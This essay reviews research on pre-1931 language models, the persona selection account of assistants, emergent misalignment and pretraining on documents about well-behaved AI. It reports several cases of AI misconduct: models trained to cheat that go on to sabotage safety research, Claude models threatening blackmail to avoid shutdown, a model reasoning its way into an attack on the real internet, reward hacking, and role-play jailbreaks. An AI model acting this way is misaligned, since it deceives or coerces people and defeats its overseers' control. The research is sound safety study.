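The first remedy now has something close to a practical test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They built it for other purposes, such as studying how well a model can forecast events after its cutoff and whether it can arrive at later inventions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

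They also trained a twin model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on average. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the many mistakes software made when transcribing the corpus from physical copies. In controlled experiments, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts into old pages. Using it would also mean that an AI had written part of the corpus.

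*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares talkie with other models on HellaSwag, a test where a model picks the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday activity. Talkie's base model scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 65.9%. The researchers then had Claude rewrite some of the questions in old-fashioned prose with pre-1800 settings. Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% on these and talkie scored 52.3%. Much of talkie's deficit on HellaSwag therefore seems to come from the test's modern English.

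Talkie is still far too weak for the work that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Given examples of Python functions, it can sometimes write a new one, but only if the answer is a single simple line or a small change to an example. It once turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. They also estimated that they could collect enough old text to match the original ChatGPT, though that would still only reach the abilities of a 2022 chatbot. In September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still counted talkie among the largest models of its kind.

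The cutoff doesn't have to be so early. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a series of small models with different cutoff years, and their average scores on general tests all fell between 39.4 and 41.8. So giving up a few years of text seems to reduce general ability only slightly, although these tests don't measure knowledge of recent research. A corpus that ended just before ChatGPT's release would contain very little AI-written text. But it would contain years of discussion about malign superintelligence, whereas talkie's corpus has little about artificial minds beyond stories of robots and automata.

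### Asking a modern model about the past

Hubinger and colleagues also considered the compromise of training on all available text but writing prompts only about the past. But the model has already learned what happened next. If a prompt reports a nuclear war in 2020, the model's training text from 2021 contradicts it. The model might treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that a deceptive AI has manipulated the past.

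Models trained on modern text struggle even to imitate the style of an earlier period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a model with only 774 million parameters, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, reproduced period style much better than a modern model did. Recent models have partly caught up. On the benchmark *Chronologic* (2026), talkie's base model scored 32.6 for human authenticity, against 27.4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 24.0 for Kimi K3. The two modern models scored far higher on knowledge, and Kimi K3 also matched the intended date better than talkie did. However, a modern model might write convincingly in the style of 1930 while still reasoning with what it has learned about later events.

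### Why small leaks matter

Levine and colleagues used a program that looks for anachronistic word sequences to remove later documents from the corpus, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the corpus through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

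Luo and colleagues tested for this leak with 1,025 events from after 1930. The post-trained version of talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of them, or about nine events, but did not give the right year for any of these. The leak is probably larger than this suggests, because the model showed knowledge of only 53% of the earlier events, which its corpus was supposed to cover.

Their own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913, but later text also got into its training data despite extensive filtering. They traced its information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes from long-running series. The collection's records can date a volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed with a date before 1913.

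The leaks show how hard it is to exclude anything completely from billions of tokens, even when the unwanted text is decades newer and full of names that reveal its date. A leaked page about Roosevelt does not teach a model to predict AI authors, but AI text in a modern corpus could, and it is harder to spot because it can discuss the same subjects as the human text around it.

A model trained on a corpus with no AI text might learn that AI authors never appear. If the corpus contains some AI text, the model can at best learn that AI authors are rare, and a prompt can still make an AI author the most likely one. Suppose AIs wrote 24% of the available pages, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web, and a filter removes some of the AI pages but none of the human ones. The table shows the probability of an AI author when a prompt has a feature that is 20 or 1,000 times as likely in AI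 text as in human text.

| AI pages that the filter catches | AI share of what remains | AI author, 20 times as likely | AI author, 1,000 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 73% | 8% | 63% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 6% | 76% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row uses the detection rate that Visokay and colleagues found for fully AI-generated English text. A filter that catches 99% would be good enough for ordinary prompts, but not for a prompt that asks for work people are very unlikely to produce. The last row also assumes that the model has learned an absolute rule, which even a clean corpus doesn't guarantee.

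Given the weakness that Epoch AI found in detectors, a filter would miss AI text that imitates careful researchers more often than other AI text. Careful researchers are the kind of author these prompts ask for.

### How post-training brought modern AI back

To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers they made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, instead of on modern chat transcripts. The model still followed instructions poorly, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and trained it towards the ones Claude judged better. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they had talkie chat with Claude Opus 4.6 and trained talkie on a selection of those chats.

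Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. The 7-billion-parameter version, for example, wrote in listicles afterwards. A more serious worry for the strategy is that a modern assistant helped choose which of talkie's possible replies became its usual ones. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as the judges in future.

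Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, allowing a training reply to contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". But Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and a language model selected the best replies. For a larger set of about 288,000 examples, a version of their own historical model wrote the questions, but a language model again filtered the results. So modern AI had some influence on every version, although much less than if it had written the replies freely.

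The original strategy needs only a base model and a prompt, so anyone using it could skip this step. The base version of talkie has had no training from Claude, but it is harder to use because a prompt writer would have to find a document from before 1931 whose natural continuation answers the question. A letter to a newspaper's advice column might work for a family quarrel, but there is no obvious equivalent for a question about AI safety.

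### A wise author of 1930

Even with no leaks and no modern post-training, a wise author predicted from talkie's corpus would be a wise author of 1930. Yakura and colleagues had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences about 12 contested practices with a verdict and a reason. They sampled each model repeatedly and generally used its most common verdict. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the 12 practices. On interracial marriage, talkie's reference answer was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It also called hitting a misbehaving child justifiable, although its answers to that question were divided.

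The researchers chose practices on which people disagree, so the two models would presumably agree more often about everyday honesty or kindness. Talkie's verdicts are also an imperfect guide to what people in 1930 thought. They matched majority opinion on five of the eight questions taken from old Gallup polls. The earliest of these polls dates from 1936, so some of the mismatch may reflect changes in opinion after 1930.

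Much of the mismatch could also come from who got into print. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate talkie's corpus. They show talkie refusing to let a black professor teach its child and calling women intellectually inferior. Many people who would have disagreed never published anything, or published work that nobody has digitised. A prompt can increase the weight on authors who are rare in the corpus, but it cannot recover the judgment of people who are absent from it.

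Polay and colleagues also criticise the developers for doing little to prevent such replies. After the release, the developers added a separate model that flags offensive messages and hides them behind a button, but this doesn't change what talkie generates. They had described stronger safeguards as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already biased the model. Both criticisms raise problems for the strategy. Post-training could make talkie's answers more decent, but the decency would then come from modern people or modern AI rather than from a wise author in the corpus.

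A more capable model could also make a prejudiced author seem more careful. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". A model with 107 million parameters wrote about a stock villain, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A model with 349 million parameters wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. This result comes from only one prompt, and the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice when given a neutral opening.

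Some text in an old corpus can be used to correct errors elsewhere in it. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people who talked to talkie noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups harshly. The corpus must also include some writers who applied the principle consistently, and a prompt could favour them. However, a prompt writer today knows which dissenters to choose because opinion has since moved towards them. One participant wondered which of our own beliefs will shock future generations, and someone prompting a model trained on text from 2026 has to choose a wise author without knowing this.

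Historical models could help test whether this is possible. Researchers could describe a wise person in terms that a reader in 1913 would have accepted, without mentioning race or women's rights, and see whether the prompt moves a model's verdicts towards views that became common later. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, would suit this test because researchers could use the later models to see which views were gaining ground. A shift towards the later views would be some evidence that a prompt can elicit judgment ahead of its time. The corpus would have to be very clean, because leaked text from later decades could produce the same shift. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are especially hard to detect, because researchers have to elicit particular answers and judge whether they belong to the period.

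## The assistant as a persona chosen by post-training

Most people who use a language model talk to a post-trained assistant and never prompt a base model. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training has much the same effect as a good prompt. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to predict many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. They call this the persona selection model and credit the ideas behind it to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus, and Hubinger and colleagues.

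### Training examples as evidence

A base model that continues a dialogue between a user and an assistant has little information about the assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example in post-training consists of an input x and a reply y. According to Marks and colleagues, it raises the weight of personas that would probably have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. After n examples, the weight of a persona is

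P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(y₁ | x₁, persona) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, persona)

P(persona) is the persona's weight after pretraining, and each other factor is the probability that this persona would give that reply to that input. A prompt updates the author mixture in the same way, with its words in place of the training examples. Unlike a prompt, which affects only one document, training changes the network, so every later conversation starts from the new weights.

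Post-training still leaves a distribution over personas, which a conversation can shift further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain attacks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. They also accept that post-training can teach things no character in the corpus knew, such as the syntax for calling a company's software tools. They say the model then learns that the assistant is someone who knows the syntax.

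### Why cheating spreads

Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues explain this by reasoning that someone who cheats on coding tasks may well be subversive or malicious, and a malicious person behaves badly elsewhere too.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts with 98% of its weight on a conscientious assistant, 1.9% on a careless one and 0.1% on a malicious one. On an ordinary coding task, they cheat 1%, 20% and 40% of the time, respectively. One training example of cheating lowers the conscientious assistant's weight to 70%. Three lower it to less than 1%, leaving the careless assistant with 70% and the malicious one with 29%. Although the training contained only code, the model would now often answer a medical question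 as a malicious character would.

If the user had asked for the cheating, all three assistants might have complied 90% of the time. The examples would then be no evidence of which assistant was replying, so the weights would not change. Anthropic did find that explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training stopped the wider misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

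One reader of their post objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result of an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) equally well. In that experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began to generate statements about wanting to harm people. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained or in a hurry, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the theory. This objection matters in the example above because the malicious assistant's weight could never rise above 5% if it cheated only as often as the careless one.

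A co-author of the post replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately sabotaged, and that the theory predicts only that malice becomes more common than it was before training. The reader conceded that another result was harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it said that the United States had 38 states. Still, the objection is a good reason to give more weight to predictions researchers make before seeing the results.

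### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the effect of asking for an unwanted trait during training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested without the instruction, but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

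They then trained models on three datasets that cause broad misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained answers that exploit the way they are graded, and one contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment for all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The prompt had to describe the problem. For insecure code, a prompt about often making subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that left out the errors did not.

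Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training data less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. This fits the equation well, since examples that the current persona would already have produced are weak evidence for another persona. Two of their results fit it less well. First, liking bad recorder music is not obviously evidence of malice, and their suggestion that the model perceives malign intent in it came after they had seen the result. Second, some prompts brought the misalignment back after training. Telling a model that it writes insecure code could make it broadly malicious again, although no training example had used that prompt. They describe this as still mysterious.

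### Characters inside the network

Some of an assistant's everyday behaviour also seems to come from characters in the corpus. Claude writes about "our ancestors" when it explains why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Because the opening more or less set up a story about a secretive AI, the result is better evidence of which stories the model draws on than of what it would do.

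Evidence from inside the networks is harder to dismiss as play-acting. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers trained it on the activity of GPT-4o's base model on pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. In real chats, it was active on prompts that try to change who the assistant is.

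The feature already existed in the base model, so the bad fine-tuning seems to have brought out a character the network could already write. The same study also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning, and in models that had received no safety training. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features had become less active, and that turning some of them back up made the misaligned models behave well again. The bad fine-tuning had therefore weakened helpful features as well as strengthening a toxic one. However, turning the same helpful features down in the original model often did little to make it misaligned.

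Lu and colleagues mapped a much wider range of characters. They had three post-trained models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each role, under five prompts. They averaged each model's internal activity for every role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the end with the reviewers and consultants.

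When Lu and colleagues fed the same answers to the base version of Gemma 2, they found nearly identical directions. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in the same way, but not that it would write them unprompted, since the post-trained version wrote the answers. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that emotions were as easy to detect in base models' activity as in post-trained models' activity.

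Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased, because features learned in pretraining could be easier to interpret than those learned later, and researchers would therefore find mostly pretraining features. Post-trained models do have some new features, often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

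The selection is also fairly easy to undo. Lu and colleagues gave the three models prompts telling them to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the request alone. In two of the models, the researchers then kept internal activity along the assistant direction from falling below its typical level. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

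### Traits from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that fit the theory less well. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and starts to give subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the chats with insults.

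In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote one. Writing about a spiteful person is not evidence that the writer is spiteful, so by that reasoning the assistant should have stayed the same. The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model. They propose that the network carries over behaviour between situations that its internal states represent as similar. An insulted adviser in a story is apparently similar enough to an insulted assistant for behaviour to carry over from one to the other.

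Whether the assistant picks up a character's habit depends heavily on how much the character resembles it. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped. On average, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of chats and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit.

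Moral views spread in the same way. The researchers wrote stories in which a character argues either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. The stories otherwise differed only in the university named on a sweatshirt or cup. GPT-4.1 sided with future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when the characters from elite universities did, and in 21.1% when those characters took the opposite side.

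This result is relevant to prompts about wise authors because the researchers found that base models also carry over habits between similar characters. A model that predicts a wise adviser may therefore pick up traits from every similar fictional adviser, including traits unrelated to wisdom. However, the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of artificial stories, and mixing in text more like a normal corpus substantially weakened the effect in base models.

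### Whether the persona explains everything

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the assistant persona accounts for. In one extreme view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask. It could take the mask off in an unusual situation, so knowing the assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the system does. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a program. Any goals then belong to the assistant, and making the system safe means giving the assistant good intentions.

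An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with one character, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and another, Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the system to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so if the system switches to him, it would deceive its users even though neither character is dishonest.

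The network might also predict a whole story around the character. The assistant could then be sincerely helpful now and be corrupted later in the story. This resembles Nardo's worry about heroes who turn into villains, but here the danger is in the plot, so examining the assistant's present character would not reveal it.

One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for calculating a probability with dice and tails for planning to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model tended to give a higher probability to the result that led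 to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

A pure predictor would have no reason to expect a coin to land the way the assistant would like. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions the base model. But the result has several possible explanations. The network might have preferences of its own, it might predict stories that turn out well for the assistant, or the assistant's traits might have spread to the other characters the network writes.

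Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona to explain most behaviour. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the network already had, and adapting an existing character is probably easier than building a new source of goals. But networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have become superhuman at chess and Go without human examples, so a network can learn to pursue a goal without imitating anyone. The first reason applies less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they found it plausible that it would.

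### What reinforcement learning may add

The essay *RL creates split personas* accepts that post-training strengthens the assistant persona, but argues that long reinforcement learning also teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each context. If some coding tasks reward cheating, training on them pushes the model towards cheating both in general and on similar tasks. Training on other tasks cancels the general push but leaves much of the specific one. The model could then behave very well in conversation and badly in complicated coding work.

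The essay's main example is an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the model was connected to the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. If training never penalises attacks on the real internet and sometimes rewards them, a model earns no extra reward by concluding that its surroundings are real. Such a model could still answer correctly if someone asked whether its surroundings were real.

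The essay offers no new experiments. Anthropic also reported that its most recent model stopped when it realised it was working in a real environment. In response, the essay speculates that this model had probably received less reinforcement learning. A reader added a result from an Anthropic risk report that doesn't fit the simple story about cheating well. Training Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of cheats made it strongly reward-seeking but not broadly malicious. The same reader had helped build test models that try to please a particular authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and doubted that "persona" was the right word for this, since no familiar type of person is like that.

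These cases suggest that reinforcement learning can produce dispositions that no author in the corpus had. The persona selection model can describe a system with different characters in different contexts, since it does not require the assistant to be the same everywhere. But it is then much less useful in practice, because people who have seen only the assistant's good character in chat could not safely predict what it will do in a coding task.

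*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true of current systems but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence. The corpus contains no real example of a kind, superintelligent being, so the network would have to extrapolate from the characters it has. A network that became more intelligent through rewards for solving maths and programming problems would also probably end up with different values from people who became much more intelligent, because those rewards would not change its persona in the way that learning and reflection would change their values.

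This is the corpus ceiling applied to character instead of ability. One reader replied that people have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either, so the comparison depends on how people would become more intelligent. Another expected the motives from training to persist as the system improved, since nothing would make it suddenly start predicting a different character. That reader also suggested aiming first for trustworthy human-level AI safety researchers, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues proposed. The second reply seems right about gradual improvement, but it assumes that the motives were good initially and that later rewards would not weaken them.

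### Characters that developers write

Developers increasingly write down the character they want an assistant to have. Anthropic's early ideal was an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, the company trained for only helpfulness and harmlessness in its 2022 work on human feedback, because the researchers thought other methods would suit honesty better. Later that year, Anthropic introduced a constitution, a list of principles that a model used to criticise and revise its own answers. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's current constitution as an attempt to create a new kind of character. Some of the traits they would like an assistant to have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working with many copies of itself, are rare in fiction and have no close equivalent in people.

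In the original strategy, a prompt about a wise person might bring out a novelist's idea of wisdom, and the prompt writer would have trouble distinguishing it from the real thing. A developer who writes a constitution openly invents the character, so the question becomes whether the trained system acts as the character would, rather than whether a real author stands behind it. Developers can partly check this, for example by testing whether a supposedly honest assistant lies when a lie would earn it a higher score. A system that passes such tests could still have poor judgment, because the character is limited by the developer's understanding of wisdom, just as a novelist's character is limited by the novelist's.

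Under the persona selection model, developers training such a character should also ask what sort of person would give each reply. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions, or to say that it can't reveal them. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is what a liar would say, and training on it should make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. Marks and colleagues have a similar worry about training a warm, humanlike assistant to deny having emotions, because a person who did that would seem to be hiding something.

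No constitution can cover every situation, and the corpus supplies the rest of the character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that post-training may assemble an assistant from fragments of many speakers, including values nobody intended. The university experiment is a small example, since no developer would intend sweatshirts to determine an assistant's view of future generations. A longer constitution would leave fewer gaps, but Marks and colleagues also want to change what fills them by giving the model better examples of AI before post-training begins.

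## Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

When a prompt introduces its speaker as an AI, a base model has to predict how an AI would behave, mainly from the text about AI in its training corpus. That text includes science fiction about malevolent computers and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse, and whether adding documents about well-behaved AI makes them behave better. They call these effects self-fulfilling misalignment and self-fulfilling alignment.

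### Fifteen million invented documents

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage that uses longer and better documents. Each model cost about $35,000. The four main models differed only in what their training data contained about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove nearly everything about AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds, or about 9% of the pretraining data in total. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents. One model's invented documents showed AI behaving well, and the other's showed AI behaving badly.

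The documents were based on questions from the test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions based on essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI with almost any goal. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the designing AI's values. For each question, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. In total they produced about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens.

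To score a model, the researchers told it that it was an AI, asked the questions, and counted how often it picked the misaligned action. They averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the answers. They also used 1,503 textbook-based questions that had no matching documents. They then gave all the models the same post-training and tested them again.

| Documents added or removed | Misaligned answers, article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
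|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Good AI, at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad AI, at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |

Documents about good AI had a large effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. Documents about bad AI had a much less consistent effect. Spreading them throughout pretraining raised the misalignment score by only six points and made no difference on the textbook questions. After post-training, the resulting model had a lower misalignment score than the ordinary model. Only the models that received these documents late stayed worse than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure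 to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training.

The 45% baseline is also less alarming than it looks. The researchers reversed the answers half the time, so a model that understood none of the questions and always chose the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model favoured one answer position more than the other models did, so some of the improvement from 45% to 9% could come from understanding this kind of question better. Confusion can't explain the 74% from late insertions, so that result is better evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than the headline rise from 45% to 51%.

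Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, while adding them only late in training lowered it to 47%. The largest drops were 11 points each, on two reasoning tests, when the documents were added throughout. Each condition had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to chance.

### What the model predicts when an AI is speaking

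The proposed mechanism is the same author mixture, restricted to AI speakers. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model predicts for a persona. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" selects the persona, and the corpus determines which behaviour the model predicts for it. The persona selection model rests on the same assumption about the character that post-training later refines.

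Adding documents that amount to 1% of the corpus could be enough because they can far outnumber the relevant documents already there. Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary text shows an AI making a high-stakes choice, and that it chooses badly half the time. If developers add good examples amounting to 1% of the corpus, the share of bad choices in these documents drops from 50% to about 5%. Adding the same amount of bad examples would instead raise it to about 95%.

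This simple count predicts effects of equal size in both directions, which is roughly what happened when the documents were inserted late. It doesn't explain why bad examples had so little effect when they were present throughout. In the model trained with them throughout, the rate of misaligned answers even fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of documents about bad AI had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

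This approach is nearly the reverse of the 2023 proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, which tried to keep the model predicting humans. Developers instead accept that the model will predict an AI and try to improve that AI. This suits chatbots and removes the need for a near-perfect filter. When good documents were added, also filtering the corpus made little difference after post-training. The score was 16% with the filter and 13% without it.

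The comparison isn't a fair test of keeping AI authors out, though, because the researchers told the filtered model that it was an AI. It then had to predict a kind of speaker it had almost no information about, and its answers to personality questionnaires were close to random. Someone following the 2023 proposal would instead have given it the opening of a letter or a paper by a careful person.

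The good behaviour in these documents, like that in a written constitution, does not come from a real author. The main question is whether a model trained on the documents will act like their characters or only describe what such characters do.

### Good answers and good conduct

Tice and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their questions to check that the right answers were clear. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. So the questions are easy for a model that can recognise the approved answer, and a low misalignment score can't show whether the model would act on that answer.

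A reader of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect arose because the test questions closely resembled the training documents. The results on the textbook questions partly address this concern, but those questions have the same format and cover many of the same dangers. Two other results suggest that the effect is narrow. The documents hardly changed the models' scores on the main personality traits, and stories about kind AI did much worse than the documents based on the test. Those stories included public-domain novels rewritten to add an AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, steadfast AI companion.

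The documents also did not protect the models from later harmful training. All four main models became broadly misaligned after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The model that had learned from good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Further training on harmless data did less damage. The summary of *Alignment Pretraining* posted in December 2025 reported that such training pushed models back towards their scores before post-training, but the revised paper found that they kept their post-training scores.

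OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) was the most direct test of conduct. The researchers took a base model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, programming and reasoning problems, with no safety training that could hide the effect of the documents.

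On the original questionnaire, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than before. This order did not hold in more realistic tests. The models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the model trained on good documents did better on a test of blackmail, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where models worked as agents, such as programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

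Both kinds of document gave chat scores at least as good as no documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment might make the subject more prominent for the model, whatever the AI in the documents does. If so, part of the benefit in other experiments might come from the topic rather than the good example. Ruling this out would require a control with documents about bad AI, or about AI doing nothing morally interesting.

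This is strong evidence against inferring a model's behavior from its questionnaire answers, at least for these documents. It is weaker evidence against the whole approach, because the model saw only 340 million tokens of these documents and OpenAI did not try other kinds, such as explanations of the principles a model should follow.

### Documents that explain the character

Anthropic's researchers had better results with documents of that kind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model working with a fictional company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some Claude models threatened to expose him. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not covered this kind of situation, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of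 a dramatic story about an AI. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the explanation, since another name would weaken the connection to the character that post-training had selected.

Researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI behaving admirably, followed by a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories specifically targeted blackmail. Many described everyday conversations in which the AI sets boundaries, copes with criticism or stays calm, and they narrated its thoughts as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

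Stories worked here, although they had failed for Tice and colleagues. The reasons narrated in these stories might explain the difference, or Anthropic's larger models might be better at applying lessons from quiet stories to dramatic tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that stories about any AI that is kind and ethical might work equally well.

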